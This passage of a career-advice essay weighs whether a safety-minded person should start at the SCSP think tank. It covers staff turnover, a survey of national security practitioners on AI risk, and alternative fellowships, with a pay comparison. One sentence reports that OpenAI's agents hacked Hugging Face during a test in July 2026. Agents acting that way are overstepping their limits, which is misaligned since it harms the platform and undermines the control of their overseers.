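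**From SCSP to government.** This move matters most to an ambitious junior employee, but the evidence for it is weak. Staff pages list only current employees, so they omit people who left for government.

Comparing two versions of the page gives some idea of turnover. The earlier version, which was online in May 2026 but which SCSP probably wrote in 2025, lists a little over 50 people. At least 16 of them had left by August, including several associate directors and a vice president, so SCSP loses people at more than one level. If the text does date from 2025, they may have left over a year or more.

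SCSP's page doesn't say where former staff went. Addis Goldman, a former associate director, is now a freelance writer and researcher in Seattle, according to his author page at The Wire China. We can't generalize from his case to the others. Some of them may well be in government, but the comparison can't show that.

The career of one vice president on the earlier page, who has since left, isn't evidence that SCSP helps people get into government, because he moved to the White House from Schmidt's commission, NSCAI, before he had worked at SCSP. He led classified research at NSCAI, set up the work on technology competition with China at the National Security Council in 2021, and joined SCSP the same year. NSCAI was a government body with staff on loan from other departments, so its people could move into other government jobs much more easily than a 23-year-old leaving a private think tank.

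### Why biographies can't settle it

If SCSP published a full list of its former staff and half of them worked for the government, that would be good news for applicants, but it wouldn't show that SCSP got them those jobs.

SCSP hires people who were already likely to work in government. Among the associate directors on the August page, one had held a full-time federal job before joining, and three others had interned with the armed forces, the Commerce Department or an embassy. Anyone with that record and an interest in national security has a fair chance of a government job whichever think tank they join. The senior staff had even stronger government ties. One had spent 32 years at the CIA, so there would be no reason to credit SCSP if he went back into government.

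If the people SCSP hired entered government noticeably more often than similar people it nearly hired, SCSP would deserve some of the credit. The biographies on its website don't allow this comparison because they leave out the people SCSP turned down. They also list jobs in order without explaining how anyone got them, so a reader can't tell whether a boss at SCSP recommended someone or the person simply applied through the federal jobs site.

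An applicant can fairly easily get better evidence than this by asking in the interview where the team's last few research assistants went, then contacting two or three of them to find out who helped them get there.

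## Whether a safety-minded person should start at SCSP

SCSP has no safety team, so the case for starting there depends on where the job leads. It can be put as five premises:

1. American national security bodies will have a large say in the rules for advanced AI.
2. People in those bodies lack expertise in AI safety, or would welcome colleagues who have it.
3. A junior job at SCSP gives access to those people.
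4. The work does little to speed up a dangerous race.
5. The employee's own judgement survives the job.

If all five hold, a year or two at SCSP could be worth it even if nothing the employee writes there concerns safety. If the third fails, SCSP has no special advantage over other employers, and a safety-minded person can probably find a better one.

### Who will make the rules

In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee then asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The Senate Armed Services Committee came closer to making a rule in July, when it approved language barring AI from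 any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The Pentagon's decisions are more routine and probably matter more. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told it to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and give its staff the most advanced models faster. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also quote the Pentagon's January AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A safety-minded person could read this as a reason to work at the Pentagon or as a warning that they might not be welcome there.

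The first premise, that national security bodies have a large say in AI policy, seems safe, though state governments also shape it. California and New York have both passed laws that make the leading AI developers more open about risk, and 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* points out that one capable person can have an outsized influence in a state government. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to reduce large-scale risks.)

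### Would officials want safety expertise?

The best evidence on the second premise is a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed it. The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries, and 87% had worked for the US government. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, told Mauro (2026) that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach.

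The answers are more worried than the Pentagon's strategy would suggest:

- The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%, so this is hardly a consensus.
- About a quarter (26%) saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050.
- On the trade-off between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.
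- Only 10% would give priority to developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

The headline result is weaker than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), announces that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority was 61%, or about 34, of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers, which leaves about 25 who clearly thought the risk was too high.

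The sample also leans towards people who already care about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. According to the survey, recruitment may have over-represented people interested in AI risk, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. On the other hand, the survey closed just before news of the Hugging Face hack, which presumably would have made respondents more worried.

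So the survey shows that a safety-minded newcomer would find sympathetic people among the officials who deal with AI most, but it can't show what a typical colonel thinks. It is decent evidence for the "would welcome it" half of the premise.

The "lack expertise" half is true, but it helps some applicants much more than others. In their written answers, many respondents complained that senior officials lack technical knowledge and that the government has no independent way to test AI systems, so it has to rely on what companies tell it. An engineer who can design those tests would fill the gap, while a history graduate who has read a lot about alignment mostly wouldn't, though they might help officials understand the engineer.

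### What access a junior job gives

SCSP's senior staff are clearly well connected, but it is unclear how much a 22-year-old employee would benefit from their connections. Research assistants on the events team send invitations to senior officials' offices, but the schedulers there are unlikely to remember who sent them. Associate directors help run private roundtables, which gives them a better chance to get to know people.

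Junior staff at SCSP don't decide its positions, so a safety-minded one would spend two years refining other people's arguments. That is a drawback, but junior jobs nearly everywhere share it. 80,000 Hours says that for someone just starting out, the larger benefit of working at a think tank is usually career capital. It describes junior researchers who follow a senior colleague into a new administration, and says that many junior congressional staff come from think tanks.

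The next chance to follow a boss into a new administration comes in January 2029. Someone who joined SCSP in 2027 could be well placed by then if they won promotion and their boss got a post. Both are uncertain, and there is little evidence so far that SCSP's junior staff go on to government jobs.

Some of the contacts could be directly useful for safety. Elissa Slotkin, who co-chairs SCSP's robotics commission, introduced a bill in March 2026 to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for lethal force, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons. A staff member who works on the commission would have a work reason to talk to her aides. This is probably the best kind of access SCSP can offer a junior person, but it depends on being assigned to work like this.

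How long someone should spend building contacts depends on when they expect the big decisions about AI to be made. 80,000 Hours suggests that anyone who expects them within three to five years should move towards AI-focused work sooner, while still building career capital. The median respondent to the security survey expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2032. On that forecast, one or two years of general experience is reasonable, but five is too many.

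### Helping the race, and changing one's mind

The most serious moral objection is to the fourth premise. SCSP exists to help America win the AI race, and if talk of a race makes an AI disaster more likely, its staff are adding to the risk they fear.

One reply is that SCSP would fill the job anyway. If the next candidate would do it about as well, the employee contributes little to the race by taking it. This seems right for a research assistant who books speakers, and roughly right for most associate directors. But the argument applies to the benefits too. If SCSP's output would be much the same without them, employees can't also claim to be steering it towards safety, though they would still gain career capital.

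The argument also gets weaker as people get better at the job, because a gifted writer who makes the case for a national effort to build AGI is not easily replaced. A safety-minded person should turn that assignment down. Work on biological threats, or on protecting American models from theft, is much easier to defend. Before accepting an offer, applicants can ask which projects the team has planned.

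A safety-minded person who avoided SCSP would still meet the competition framing elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a larger name in the field, says in *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program* that the programme aims to help policymakers "responsibly win and manage" the competition with China. Unlike SCSP, CNAS has also hired specifically for safety. Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, a 2025 list of recommended jobs, includes CNAS roles on misaligned AI and on AI that improves itself.

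The fifth premise is the hardest to test. People tend to pick up the views of colleagues they like and bosses they want to impress, and SCSP's chairman both holds the founding view and funds the organization. Nobody seems to have measured how much SCSP's staff change their minds. A measurement would also be hard to interpret, because someone who becomes more worried about China after studying it for a year may have learned facts that justify the worry.

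Still, the employee can take an easy precaution before starting by writing down their answers to a few specific questions, such as whether the US should release open models stronger than China's and whether they would support a six-month pause to fix a dangerous fault. They can also write down what evidence would change their mind. A friend outside national security can go through the answers with them every few months. If the answers have changed and the employee can't say what evidence changed them, it is probably time to leave.

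### Being typed as a China hawk

80,000 Hours warns that people in policy can lose flexibility by becoming too closely tied to one party or set of issues. Party is a minor worry at SCSP, which has advisers and partners on both sides. A bigger worry is becoming tied to competition as an issue, since SCSP has "competitive" in its name.

In the Pentagon or Congress, a reputation for being tough on China would rarely hurt. It might even help someone who later argues for caution, because they would be harder to dismiss as naive about Beijing. It could hurt with organisations that work on agreements with China, or with Chinese researchers deciding whom to trust. But people who are tough on China and people who favour agreements overlap more than the label suggests. In the survey, 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons.

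The practical answer is to publish something on another subject under one's own name.

### What else they could do with the time

Published career advice gives little support for starting at SCSP. In *AI policy and strategy research*, 80,000 Hours names organisations whose work it thinks is especially likely to help, including RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but not SCSP. The shorter list in 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?* (2026) also omits SCSP. Wildeford, who works at IAPS, doesn't list it either, despite applying no ideological filter.

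These omissions are mild evidence against SCSP, because none of the advisers claims to give a complete list and they belong to much the same professional community (80,000 Hours includes its own main funder among its top organisations). They were also mostly choosing places that do good work on AI, while the case for SCSP is about career capital. For building career capital, 80,000 Hours says many entry-level jobs worth considering won't focus on AI at all.

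The stronger argument against starting at SCSP is that there are five alternatives. Horizon pays people to work in government offices and think tanks, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms. RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation, takes fellows at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, and *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, a notice on effectivealtruism.org, summarises the terms. The other three programmes are IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* and CNAS's six-month internships.

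| Programme | Weekly pay, full-time | Length | Who can apply | Safety content | Placement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP research assistant, events | $880–$1,040 | 6 months | Students | Little | About one in seven of one group got permanent SCSP jobs |
| Horizon junior fellow | About $1,500 | 6 months, renewable once | Usually under 3 years' work and no PhD | Depends on the host think tank | Over 90% of alumni at all levels enter full-time policy or government jobs |
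| RAND fellow | About $770–$3,850, if the stipend is annual | Usually 6 months, renewable up to 3 years | Undergraduate to mid-career, able to get a US or UK clearance | High on AI security | No rate given |
| IAPS fellow | $1,500, or $1,750 in Washington or London | 12 weeks, often extended | Any background, remote in many countries | High | Names employers, no rate |
| GovAI fellow, Washington | $1,750 | 12 weeks | Anyone with the right to work in the US | High | Names employers, no rate |
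| CNAS intern | About $455 | 6 months | Anyone able to work in Washington | Depends on the team | No rate given |

SCSP pays $22 to $26 an hour for a 40-hour week. GovAI pays $21,000 over twelve weeks, which is between 1.7 and 2 times as much per week. But SCSP pays for longer, so the totals are close, at roughly $23,000 to $27,000 for SCSP and $21,000 for GovAI, and a GovAI fellow is free to earn more from mid-April. CNAS pays about half of what SCSP does, so SCSP is the better choice for someone without savings.

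The bigger difference is the daily work. Unlike people in SCSP's events job, GovAI fellows spend most of their three months on their own research project, with an expert supervisor, and can leave with a report to show employers.

Horizon's 90% is the only real placement rate in the table, and it is impressive even though it is self-reported. Some of it reflects whom Horizon selects, and selection is also why biographies can't show what SCSP does for its staff. But Horizon also helps fellows find a host through introductions and interview practice, and nearly all of them get one.

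All of this assumes that the applicant has a choice. Horizon, GovAI and IAPS had all closed applications for their 2027 programmes by the autumn of 2026, so those fellowships aren't options for a student who wants to start in January and hasn't already applied. The time objection has very little force for a student who would otherwise spend another term waiting, though it does have force for someone who turns down a better offer to join SCSP.

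Some of the programmes can be combined with a job at SCSP. Horizon's training from January to March is part-time and remote, so a junior fellow could work at SCSP until June and start a placement in the summer. GovAI may take current researchers at Washington think tanks part-time, which could suit an associate director. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* takes about five hours a week for five months, pays $5,000 and requires fellows to publish a memo on a safety problem in frontier AI. An SCSP employee would need to check that their contract allows outside work, but the fellowship could give someone in an events job the published safety work that their CV would otherwise lack.

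### Four cases

**A US student without technical training** is the person SCSP suits best. They should apply to Horizon and GovAI first, since both take students and GovAI has no fixed degree requirement, and also to SCSP. A research post at SCSP would be a good result. The events job is worth taking if they don't get a fellowship, preferably with some safety writing on the side.

After six months to a year at SCSP, a safety-minded person should compare any promotion offered there with a job in Congress. Most congressional jobs require few formal credentials, and 80,000 Hours thinks three years in Congress often signals more practical policy knowledge than three years at a think tank. But the hours are long and entry-level pay is low.

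**A machine learning engineer** has the skills that the survey's respondents say the government lacks, but SCSP would make limited use of them. It has few technical staff to learn from and pays its associate directors at most $91,500. In a listing for an AI security resident, RAND offers $118,500 to $261,400 for fixed-term work that can include modelling threats to AI systems. However, the job requires a Secret clearance.

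The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for national security risks, is another good option. An engineer who wants to leave technical work for policy could try a full Horizon fellowship, which pays $130,000. SCSP makes sense for them mainly if they want to write for officials and those routes have failed.

SCSP's adverts don't ask for US citizenship, but most of the benefit of working there depends on it. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* notes that most federal roles require citizenship, and only citizens can get a US security clearance. Someone who expects to become a citizen soon can treat SCSP much as an American would. For other non-citizens, the contacts are a good deal less useful.

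IAPS is the better choice for most people who aren't US citizens. It takes remote fellows in many countries and helps pay for the two weeks all fellows spend in Washington, though it can't sponsor work visas. GovAI requires the right to work in the US, and so did Horizon in 2025. RAND is open to British citizens and to people who have lived in the UK for at least a year. A fellow who later joins their own government may have more influence there than they would as a permanent outsider in Washington.

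The decision is different for a mid-career official, who already has the contacts. Their credibility would help SCSP, so the worry about strengthening the competition framing is much more serious for them than for a student. They would also be senior enough to change what SCSP works on. Before signing, an experienced director could reasonably ask to lead a project on how large an American lead is enough and how to use it for safety. If SCSP agreed in writing, the job could be more valuable than any of the junior ones. If it refused, the official would have learned how much room they had to change its work.

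Officials who want to retrain have other choices. Horizon now takes senior fellows with about 12 years' experience and pays them $190,000 or more. Its Career Accelerator, advertised in the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), is partly for experienced policy people who have recently become interested in AI. The change can happen quickly, as it did for Yvette Bourcicot, previously a senior civilian official in the US Army, who used an IAPS fellowship to help put state AI safety laws into effect.
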